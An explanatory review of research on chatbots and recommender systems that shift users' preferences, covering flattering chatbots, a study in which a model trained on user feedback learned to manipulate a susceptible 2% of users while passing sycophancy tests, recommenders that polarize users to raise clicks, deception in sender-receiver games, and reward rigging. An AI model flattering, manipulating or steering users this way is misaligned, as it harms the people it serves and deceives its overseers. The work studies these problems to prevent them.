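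Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group ($d = 0.19$). The flattering group was also less satisfied with real-life social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group ($d = 0.20$), though both groups spent about as much time with other people.

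The first of these results doesn't require any change in what people want. Participants were asked about the chatbot they had been using, and someone who has always wanted to feel understood will prefer a chatbot that seems more understanding. The drop in social satisfaction is harder to explain that way. Because assignment was random, the flattering chatbot seems to have changed how people judged their friends and families. The drop was associated with how close the chatbot came to making people feel as understood as other people did. The effect is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had listed this measure in advance as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

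In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without labels and picked one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### What users approve of in real conversations

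Experiments with paid volunteers can't show how often assistants change what people want in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, using an automated classifier to look for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's verdict without any reasoning of their own. Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

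The team then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Where the text showed signs that the harm had already happened, approval was still above average if users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average if they seemed to have judged or acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues explain that users in the second group often expressed regret, as when people who had sent a message drafted by Claude wrote that "it wasn't me." People who have accepted a false belief usually don't know that it is false, so they have no reason to regret it yet.

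These data don't establish that Claude changed anyone's preferences. The researchers saw only single conversations and did not measure what the same person wanted before or afterward. They also can't tell how a user would have rated a different reply, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. The data do show that, on average, approval gave no warning of the risk.

### The case against training on raw approval

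Errors in users' ratings become errors in an assistant trained on them. A developer who compared ratings after one session of Kirk and colleagues' trial would have trained the assistant to be warmer. Its users would then become more interested in AI companionship, and their later ratings would probably favor warmth too.

Raw approval also rewards a system for finding the people who are easiest to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, and programmed some of those users to approve of harmful encouragement. The model learned to provide it. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and treated everyone else normally.

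It may seem odd that the other 98% didn't outvote them. Suppose that $p_g$ is the share of users in group $g$, $\pi_g$ is how the model behaves toward that group, and $R_g$ is the average approval that this behavior earns. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_g p_g\, R_g(\pi_g).$$

If the model can tell the groups apart, training can adjust each $\pi_g$ separately. The behavior that earns the most approval from the susceptible group is then the same whether that group makes up half of all users or 2%, though learning may be slower when the group is smaller and provides fewer examples. The majority would protect the susceptible minority only if the model had to treat everyone alike.

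Average satisfaction would therefore look good even while the model treated a few users much worse. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce such targeting without anyone intending it, but it used simulated people and a model that is tiny by current standards, so it can't be used to estimate how often commercial assistants behave this way.

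Companies rarely train on raw approval alone. To test something closer to real practice, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 responses to each, and kept the one the model scored highest. If the model rewarded disempowerment, choosing from more responses should have raised the rate of disempowering replies, and if it penalized disempowerment, the rate should have fallen. The rate barely changed, so this preference model neither shares the bias in users' thumbs-up ratings nor corrects for it.

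The best argument for relying on users' approval is that they know things about their own lives that developers can't. Ignoring their ratings would replace their judgment with the company's. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may partly reflect a real and lasting desire to defer to someone else, and people defer to doctors and lawyers for good reasons. The low ratings where users expressed regret also suggest that ratings can reflect harm once people see the consequences.

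Collecting ratings later, when there are consequences to see, is more promising than changing the question. Asking about helpfulness would have worked in Kirk and colleagues' trial, where people didn't find the warm versions more helpful, but it would have failed in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, whose participants found the flattering chatbot more helpful as well as more understanding. A developer could ask a month later whether the advice had worked out, or check an outcome that doesn't depend on the user's feelings about the assistant. Both are slower and more expensive than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and few users would answer the later question.

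### Which of these shifts call for a discount

The shift toward personal values that Rahman and colleagues found was gone by the next task, so it is a reason to discount records from the minutes after a conversation, but not people's preferences in general. A developer who wants to know a user's values could ask before the conversation or some days later. The timing matters more if people make a binding choice while the shift lasts. Someone who votes or resigns right after discussing it with an assistant may be acting on priorities that would have faded by the evening.

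The evidence doesn't show whether the reluctance to apologize lasts. If it does, part of the remedy is to correct the false belief behind it, for instance by having the assistant present the other person's side. Giving less weight to the user's wishes would leave that belief in place.

The growing wish for AI companionship and the lower satisfaction with friends are better candidates for lasting changes in what people want, since both appeared over weeks of use. Neither has been shown to last by a second measurement after a break. Even if both did last, that alone wouldn't justify discounting them. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial also came to like the cold model more over the weeks, and a developer has no obvious reason to distrust a liking that grew with experience.

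The case for a discount is stronger when people want something more while enjoying it less, because their own ratings give a reason to doubt the want. A company could stop treating such a user's return visits as approval and still count what they say about helpfulness, but it would have trouble attributing the pattern to its own design. The figures that Kirk and colleagues report imply that about 25% of people with a warm model showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with a cold one. Unless warmth also prevented the pattern in some people, roughly five in six of the warm model's users who showed it would have done so with the cold model too. It is unknown whether the cold model would have caused it in them, because no comparison group went without AI for the month while giving the same weekly ratings. A company can still detect the pattern in an individual user, but only if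 it keeps asking how much that person enjoys the conversations as well as counting how often they come back.

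## Estimating and penalizing a preference shift before deployment

The experiments on X and with the steered Llama model measured people after a system could have changed them, but a company would rather find out before release. Carroll and colleagues propose using old logs to forecast how a new recommender would change its users' preferences, and training the recommender to avoid changes that nobody has judged safe. They have tested the idea only on simulated users.

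### From clicks to hidden preferences

At each step $t$, a recommender shows a list of items, called a slate $s_t$, and the user picks one item, $x_t$. The recommender's policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns the history of slates and picks into the next slate. The log contains the slates and picks but not the user's preferences $u_t$, which can now change from step to step. The picked item is worth $u_t^T x_t$ to the user when they pick it.

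To work back from picks to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, a formula for how likely a person with given preferences is to pick each item:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \;\propto\; P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, x^T u_t}$$

$P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate that items of type $x$ take up, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks what they value most. If a slate is half cooking and half football, a user who values cooking at 0.8 and football at 0.4 picks cooking about 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 83% when $\beta = 4$. If the recommender fills more of the slate with football, the user will pick football more often even if $u_t$ doesn't change, and the formula accounts for this.

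The company then trains a neural network on its logs. Given a user's slates and picks so far, the network outputs a probability for each set of preferences the user might have next. No log contains the true answer, so nobody can grade this output directly. Instead, the choice model converts it into a prediction of the user's next pick, which the log does contain:

$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\; P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

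The subscript $0{:}t$ means everything from the first step to step $t$. Training adjusts the network until the predicted picks match the real ones. Because the network has to predict picks that follow many different slates, it should also learn how slates move preferences.

To forecast the effect of a new policy $\pi'$ on a user, the company starts from that user's real history and repeats four steps:

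1. The network estimates the user's next preferences.
2. The new policy produces a slate.
3. The choice model gives the probability of each pick, and the program draws one at random.
4. The program adds the slate and the pick to the history.

Each run gives one possible future for a user, and the average of many runs is the forecast for that user. The forecasts for all users together show whether the new policy would move people toward the same preferences.

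The old recommender may already have shifted existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have changed under a different policy. Together, these networks estimate what the user would have wanted if the platform had used that policy from the first day.

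### Safe shifts and the penalty

A forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they are fairly willing to trust and treat any large departure from those as a warning, rather than trying to define bad shifts.

Carroll and colleagues' first safe shift is no shift at all, which makes the user's initial preferences $u_0$ the baseline. They call this option very crude, since people change their minds for many ordinary reasons. The second is natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes a person would go through if they could access and take in all existing content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they substitute the preferences that a user would develop under random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Random recommendations still influence people, but they are not chosen to serve any goal.

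To measure the distance between the preferences that a policy produces and the safe ones, they score the user's picks by each and add up the differences:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^T\,(u_t^{\pi} - u_t^{\text{safe}})\big]$$

$x_t$ is the item the user picked under policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible futures. Once the all-football feed in the earlier example has raised the user's value for football from 0.4 to 0.8, each football video adds 0.4 to the distance from the user's initial preferences.

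Unlike an ordinary distance, this one can be negative, and it only registers changes that affect the items the user picked. If the same feed left the user's liking for football at 0.4 but reduced their liking for cooking from 0.8 to 0, the distance would be zero. Anyone checking whether a system has shaped a person's preferences should also look for lost tastes. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs, and one that compared $u_t^\pi$ with $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ directly would catch this case.

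In training, the company rewards engagement and subtracts both distances, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. If $r(u)$ stands for the value of the user's picks according to preferences $u$, the objective at each step is

$$r(u^\pi) - \nu_1\big[r(u^\pi) - r(u_0)\big] - \nu_2\big[r(u^\pi) - r(u^{\text{rnd}})\big],$$

which rearranges to

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, r(u^\pi) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u^{\text{rnd}}).$$

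Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$. The penalty therefore discounts the user's current preferences to a third of the total weight. The user's earlier preferences and the preferences they would have developed under a random feed get a third each. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ added up to more than 1, the system would earn a reward for showing people things they currently dislike.

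A penalty also has a price at which it stops working, because a recommender can pay for any shift with enough extra engagement. Kanwal and Tran suggest a cap instead. They compare the user's expected preferences under the policy with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$,

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u_t]\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, and allow only policies that keep every $\Delta_t$ below one limit and their total below another. No amount of engagement buys an exception. Their formula has a gap of its own, since a policy that sends a user to one extreme half the time and to the opposite extreme the other half has the same expected result as one that leaves the user in the middle. They also leave the baseline open, suggesting that for an educational system it might be a human tutor, and they report no experiments.

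### What the simulated recommenders did

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users so they could compare estimated preferences with true ones, which nobody knows for a real person. They represented content and preferences as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the user's, so it ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the exact opposite.

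The simulated users' preferences started at around 130°. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable near 80° and most predictable near 270°, where a recommender could therefore earn the most engagement. They chose this setup to give a system trained over a long horizon an incentive to shift users' preferences. Each user updated their preferences according to a theory adapted from the economic work of Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift toward preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. The users expected future slates to be full of whatever was most common in the current one.

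The training data consisted of 10,000 trajectories, each recording one user over ten steps, with 2,500 held back to check the networks. In the first test of the penalty, Carroll and colleagues used the true rules by which users changed, instead of the networks, both to train the recommenders and to score them. They compared long-horizon systems with myopic ones, which optimize only the immediate response. The table gives total scores averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

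| Preferences used to score the picks | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those a random feed would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

A perfect score over ten steps is 10. The unpenalized long-horizon system scored 7.49, so its content suited users well at the time. Judged by the preferences users started with, the same content scored −0.08, about the same as items drawn uniformly at random from the whole circle. The system had driven users toward 270°, and an item at 270° is worth −0.77 to someone who started at 130°. Higher scores from early picks, made before users had moved far, offset the low scores from later ones. The −1.09 means that, on balance, users would have mildly disliked the content if they had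 spent the same period with a random feed, which tended to move people toward 80°.

With the penalty, the long-horizon system did reasonably well by all three standards. It earned 30% less engagement, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "slightly lower," though a company that sells advertising by the view would not consider that slight. The penalized system scored better by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28). Users' preferences had still changed somewhat, and the recommender was choosing partly to suit their earlier ones. Whether that serves users depends on why their preferences changed and on whether the earlier or current preferences should be the standard.

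The penalized system scored higher on the sum, 16.05 to 6.33, as expected, since Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximize that sum. They regard the sum as a better stand-in for true value than any one of its parts, but this is an assumption the experiment can't confirm. The separate rows are more informative because they show how much the penalty reduced engagement. They also show that the myopic system, which had no penalty and didn't plan ahead, still served users' initial preferences poorly. A short horizon was not enough to prevent the drift, which bears on proposals to remove the incentive to shift preferences instead of penalizing the shifts.

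### When the model of the user is wrong

A real company would not know how its users change and would have to rely on the networks. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with a recommender trained entirely on simulated choices from the learned model, then scored it on the "true" users. The penalized system scored 5.48 for engagement, 5.61 by initial preferences and 4.43 by natural preferences, for a total of 15.52. It had reached 16.05 with perfect knowledge, so training on the learned model lowered the total only slightly.

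The learned model was less accurate when used for evaluating recommenders. For the unpenalized system trained in the same way, it estimated a score of 1.48 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.83, and a sum of 7.17 instead of 3.36. A company that saw only the estimates would have believed that this recommender served people's natural preferences tolerably well. The error probably arose because an aggressive recommender leads users into situations that the logs hardly cover. Carroll and colleagues also found that their networks were somewhat less accurate at estimating what a user would have wanted under a random feed than at the other tasks, and the penalty depends on that estimate.

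They stress that the estimates kept the systems in the right order, and the estimates did rank penalized systems correctly against unpenalized ones, where the gap is huge. But they reversed the order of the two penalized systems, giving 15.15 to the one that actually scored 15.52 and 14.87 to the one that actually scored 16.05. This matters because a company would more often choose between two similar candidates than between a good one and a terrible one.

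The choice model can be wrong too. Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving the network incorrect values of $\beta$ around the circle. The network still estimated preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of change, though larger errors made the estimates worse. Its predictions of picks also got worse as the choice model became less accurate. A company can observe picks, so it could try several choice models and keep the one that predicts them best.

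Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this check is limited because different preferences can produce exactly the same picks. The test also changed only the value of $\beta$ and kept the formula. Suppose a platform's football videos get better thumbnails and people click on them more. The formula has no term for thumbnails, so the network can fit the extra clicks only by estimating a stronger preference for football. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate and couldn't close the app. Some real users also resist recommendations. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting, and cites surveys in which users report choosing content strategically. If someone skips a video because they are afraid of liking it too much, a standard choice model treats the skip as dislike.

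A network can also count a recommender's discovery of an existing preference as a change in preference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign in which a platform promoted, between 1 and 5 a.m., short videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%. According to the paper, the platform had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted, and it had no data from which to learn this because it rarely showed them any. In a log, these users appear to have acquired a taste for celebrity content that week. If they already had that taste, no shift took place, and the recommender would be penalized for learning what they liked.

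Carroll and colleagues defend the assumption of a known choice model by comparing it with the alternatives. They argue that inferring preferences from clicks looks too hard without some such assumption, and that earlier work on preference shifts assumed even more, namely that researchers knew the entire process by which preferences change. Predicting only behavior would avoid the assumption, but it would no longer estimate preferences. This is a fair defense of the research, but a weaker basis for discounting a particular user's love of football.

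### What random recommendations do to a person

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between taking a model of changing preferences from the literature and learning one from data. Carroll and colleagues learn theirs from data. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that any such model should be psychologically plausible, and they turn three documented psychological effects into equations. In each equation, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of change.

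| Effect | Change in preferences, $u_{t+1} - u_t$ |
|---|---|
| Mere exposure: people come to like what they see often | $\gamma\,(x_t - u_t)$ |
| Operant conditioning: people move toward what turns out better than expected and away from what disappoints | $\gamma\,\lvert e_t\rvert\,(\text{sgn}(e_t)\,x_t - u_t)$ |
| Hedonic adaptation: people return to a personal baseline $\bar u$ | $\gamma\,(\bar u - u_t)$ |

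Here $e_t$ is the surprise, which is positive if the item was better than the user expected from recent experience, and $\text{sgn}(e_t)$ is its sign.

In one experiment supporting mere exposure, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products and rated their proportions. Each additional viewing raised the rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. As evidence of hedonic adaptation, Curmei and colleagues cite a study in which people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in.

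The choice of equation matters for the penalty because the equations predict different effects from a random feed. Under mere exposure, each random item pulls the user's preferences slightly toward itself. In the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, items point in all directions around zero, so the pulls cancel out and the user's original tastes fade. With their value of $\gamma = 0.1$, only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the original preference is left on average after ten items. A recommender might instead keep playing jazz to a user who values it at 0.9, and leave that value roughly unchanged. The random feed would have cut it to about 0.3. By the formula of Carroll and colleagues, each jazz track then adds about 0.6 to the distance from natural preferences, although the user's tastes have barely changed. Their experiment couldn't have revealed this because it represented preferences as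 positions on a circle, which can't weaken.

If hedonic adaptation were the only force, preferences would return to $\bar u$ whatever anyone recommended. The random feed and the engagement-maximizing feed would leave people with the same preferences, so the distance would always be zero. Under operant conditioning, a recommender that always shows the predicted favorite sends users through cycles of enthusiasm and boredom. It repeats a hit until users' expectations catch up, the next item disappoints, and their taste for it collapses. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that their equation may need revision.

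Curmei and colleagues also criticize an earlier version of the work by Carroll and colleagues for borrowing Bernheim's theory without discussing whether it describes people who use recommenders. (Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both papers.) The objection doesn't apply to the method, since the network learns from logs and doesn't use the theory. But it weakens the results, because no one has shown that the method works except on simulated users who follow the theory. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the results would carry over to real people. Curmei and colleagues didn't test their own equations on data from a working platform and don't claim that the equations would fit.

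One of their simulations strengthens the case for measuring shifts directly. They built a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences last moved, which keeps pushing them that way. When the simulated users followed the mere exposure equation, this recommender beat the standard method on both engagement and the diversity of items consumed. A company that tracked those two metrics would have preferred the recommender designed to keep changing its users' preferences.

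### Good shifts and bad ones

With either baseline, the penalty ignores whether a shift benefited the user. Someone who joins a music service hoping to learn to like opera, and succeeds, ends up far from both their initial preferences and those a random feed would have produced. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes this objection to Carroll and colleagues. It calls their reasoning promising but their execution lacking, because some users welcome the changes that content causes, and comparison with a random feed can't identify those users.

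Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies. They reply that a large distance is a reason to investigate, and that ordinary training already implies a judgment about changing people, because it sets the penalty for doing so at zero. They describe their weighted sum as a way of hedging their bets.

The reply works for a company that uses the distance to flag recommenders for review. Staff can see that a flagged recommender is turning people into opera lovers and approve it. The reply works less well for training, where the penalty applies automatically at every step, without review. The recommender would learn to offer less opera, and no one would find out which users would have been glad of it. Until companies can identify welcome shifts, they would do better to use the estimates for review and keep the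 penalty small.

### Evidence from real platforms

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run the full method of estimation, simulation and penalty on real users, though researchers have tested parts of it.

Real listening data support a more complicated version of the mere-exposure effect. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) found that interest in a new song on a music streaming service rises over the first few plays, peaks, and then declines. *Ex2Vec* (2023), which builds a model on this pattern, reports that for classic rock the probability of listening only falls with repetition. So one more recommendation can raise or lower interest, depending on how well the person already knows the song, and an equation with a constant pull toward whatever is on screen does not capture this. These studies also count listens, which are an imperfect measure of how much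 people want to hear a song.

*Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) detects shifts in real data, including a user whose interest in children's books drops sharply. But *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* describes work of this type as mainly concerned with shifts caused by factors outside the platform. For example, a parent whose child has grown up needs different recommendations, but this shift shouldn't be penalized because the recommender didn't cause it.

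In the most relevant recent test, *UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 64,729 sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform and used them to train and compare simulated shoppers. The simulated shoppers then used two recommendation policies that the platform had already compared in a randomized experiment on real customers. The paper's own simulator came closest to matching the real difference between the policies. This is the right kind of check because it tests a forecast of what changing the recommender will do. However, the outcomes were actions such as clicking and adding to the cart, and a simulator could predict all of those correctly while being wrong about whether customers' preferences had changed.

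The random baseline is also hard to obtain. Half of the simulated logs that Carroll and colleagues used came from a recommender that showed evenly mixed slates 80% of the time, so their networks trained on plenty of data from something close to a random feed. Few companies would show customers such a feed for long. KuaiRand, the best-known public dataset with random recommendations, comes from a video platform. *When Category Means Move* (2026) points out that the platform randomized within users' recommendation lists and had no separate group of users who got random content. Such data can show how people react to an unexpected video but not what they would want after a month of only random videos. Outsiders have even less data. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse* (2023), which used Amazon's book recommendations to study whether changing one's preferences had become harder, had only a biased fraction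 of the recommender's input data.

A platform could run the missing test by adding a forecast to the kind of experiment on tastes suggested earlier for Netflix or Spotify. It would predict how a new recommender will shift a particular taste, give some users that recommender and others a random feed, and check the prediction against what both groups later choose outside the platform. If the forecast was right about clicks but wrong about these choices, the hidden $u_t$ would be useful for predicting behavior but a poor basis for discounting anyone's preferences.

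Forecasting would be even harder for assistants. The forum post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* suggests research on recommenders as a starting point for AI systems that learn what people want by interacting with them. Its example is an AI that helps someone choose a meal and can ask clarifying questions. A remark about which dish is healthier or more popular might change what the person wants. The recommender in the circle experiment chose among six types of slate, whereas an assistant can say anything. A company would therefore need logs that cover far more kinds of influence, and a choice model that predicts which sentences users approve of rather than which items they pick from a list.

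## Training a system so that shifting preferences earns it nothing

A penalty leaves in place the reward a recommender gets for shifting its users' preferences, and subtracts an amount that the company has to choose. Another group of methods removes that reward. If a recommender earns the same whether or not a user comes to love football, training gives it no incentive to cause that change, and nobody has to decide whether the change is for the better. Researchers proposed most of these methods between 2020 and 2022 and tried them on toy problems. Later work has extended them and shown some of their limits.

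### When a system gains from changing its users

Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to check whether a system can gain from shifting preferences. The diagram has a node for each action the system takes, each reward, and each relevant variable in the world, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A system has a control incentive on a variable if it can increase its reward by changing that variable. This is possible only if the arrows lead from one of its actions, through the variable, to a reward.

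Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, draw the diagram for a news recommender. A recommendation affects whether the user clicks, and a click produces a reward. Companies would not object to a recommender earning reward this way. But a recommendation can also change the user's preferences, which affect later clicks and therefore later rewards. Because this path runs through the preferences, the diagram allows a control incentive on them.

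Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example of two students to explain why the diagram should include preferences, even though a platform records only clicks. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The difference must come from something that is not in the record and that recommendations can change.

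User tampering is their term for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement. Tampering is "learnable" if the recommender could earn more reward by changing the user's preferences. The recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. The definition doesn't require harm. It would also cover a music service that introduced opera gradually so that listeners came to like it and stayed subscribed.

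In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They also built in a simplified version of a finding about social media users, so that articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

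They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. With partisan users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their side and the second quarter to show mostly articles from the other side. For the rest of the session it showed articles from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. This strategy can increase total clicks. Each right-wing article shown to the strong left user reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If eight of them raised the chance of a click on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the recommender would lose 2.4 expected clicks and gain 0.35 on each later left-wing article, so it would be ahead after seven of those.

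The simulation shows that ordinary training can find such a strategy where one exists. It can't show how often one exists, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users. They also tried a crude policy that picked sources at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with the most successful one. This safer policy earned almost as much, and they find it worrying that training kept converging on tampering anyway. The result also suggests that, at least in this setting, a company would lose little by removing the incentive to tamper. But the crude policy would still have shown each partisan user about three articles from the other side, polarizing them slightly by accident.

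### Scoring each action as if preferences had developed without it

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes computing a system's score without counting the effects its actions have by changing people's preferences. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to rank them and a system that tried to change them could do damage.

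Suppose that $z$ stands for the user's preferences and $s$ for everything else that affects the reward, such as how often the user visits. An action $a$ can change both. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(s_a, z_a)]$, where the subscripts mean "as they would be after action $a$." A path-specific objective replaces this with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s_a,\, z_{\bar a})\big],$$

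where $\bar a$ is a default action. The system gets credit for its effects on $s$, but the calculation gives preferences the values they would have had under the default.

For example, a month of football videos might raise a user's value for football from 0.4 to 1, above the 0.8 they give to cooking. Ordinary training credits later football videos with 1 each, so changing the user's preferences earns more reward in the long run. If the default is that preferences stay as they were, every football video earns 0.4, however many came before it, and cooking videos always earn more. The penalty method scores the items that users actually pick, so a recommender can gain by keeping their preferences from changing. A path-specific objective also replaces those picks with the ones that a user with the default preferences would make, so it rewards neither changing preferences nor preserving them.

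Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a program that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the program can push that person into the river. Ordinary training produces a program that pushes the person and takes the short way. If training instead calculates the score as if the person were still on the path, whatever the program does, pushing gains nothing and the program goes the long way. A penalty of 11 for pushing would have the same effect, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

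If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the program does take the short way, because it starts each decision from the person's current position. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often desirable. A recommender built this way serves football to a user who has come to love it, even if the system's own earlier choices accidentally caused the change. The method removes a reason for the system to shape preferences but doesn't discount those it has already shaped.

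The company also has to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to simulate how preferences would develop under a policy the company trusts, such as random recommendations. It takes less work to use a rule of thumb about how preferences usually change, or to assume that they don't change at all.

The objective is hard to estimate in either case because it combines the visiting habits that result from one feed with the preferences that would have resulted from another, and no user ever experiences that combination. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments can't measure such effects beyond a single step. A company would have to rely on a simulator or on untestable assumptions. It would also need a causal diagram that separates preferences from everything else, and a way to observe those preferences at least partly.

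The method also blocks influence that people would welcome. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested it in two small games between a sender and a receiver. In an attack game, the sender is weak 10% of the time and can avoid being attacked by pretending to be strong. When the researchers removed the sender's influence on the receiver's decision during training, the sender learned to be honest. In a guessing game, only the sender can see a number, and it is rewarded for getting the receiver to guess that number or, occasionally, a wrong one. The same training taught the sender nothing in this game, because influencing the receiver was the only way to earn a reward. A tutor, or a music service that people join to discover new tastes, is closer to the guessing game.

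Sahbane and colleagues had better results with a shield, a program that checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects those that fail. With the shield, the sender learned the best honest policy in both games. A shield needs a precise definition of what to reject, and they had one for deception. A shield against bad preference shifts would need a rule that separates good influence from bad, and path-specific objectives were designed to avoid needing such a rule.

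### Learning what people want without steering the answer

Some systems have to learn their reward function while they work, for example by asking users questions. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied when such a system can steer what it learns. They define two properties. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the system can't change, so that its questions can only reveal the answer. Formally, if $h$ is the history of the system's actions and observations and $\mu$ is one of the possible worlds, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

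$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A process is unriggable if the system's policy $\pi$ does not change the reward function it expects to learn on average. That is, $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$ has the same value for every $\pi$. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

The main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks only one parent and will adopt whichever goal that parent recommends. Success is easier in banking, so adopting the banker's goal earns 10 and adopting the doctor's goal earns 1.

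| What the child expects the parents to say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the same answer | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer, if they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | The answer, every time | Riggable |

In the riggable case, a child who maximizes reward asks the mother, even if asking her lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. Yet that reduction makes asking her worse for both a future banker and a future doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable learning never leads to this kind of waste, and that every riggable process does under some relabeling of its reward functions.

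They use a chess game to explain why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse this and earn the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A platform that monitored only its users' average tastes could miss a similar change, in which users swapped tastes and the average stayed the same.

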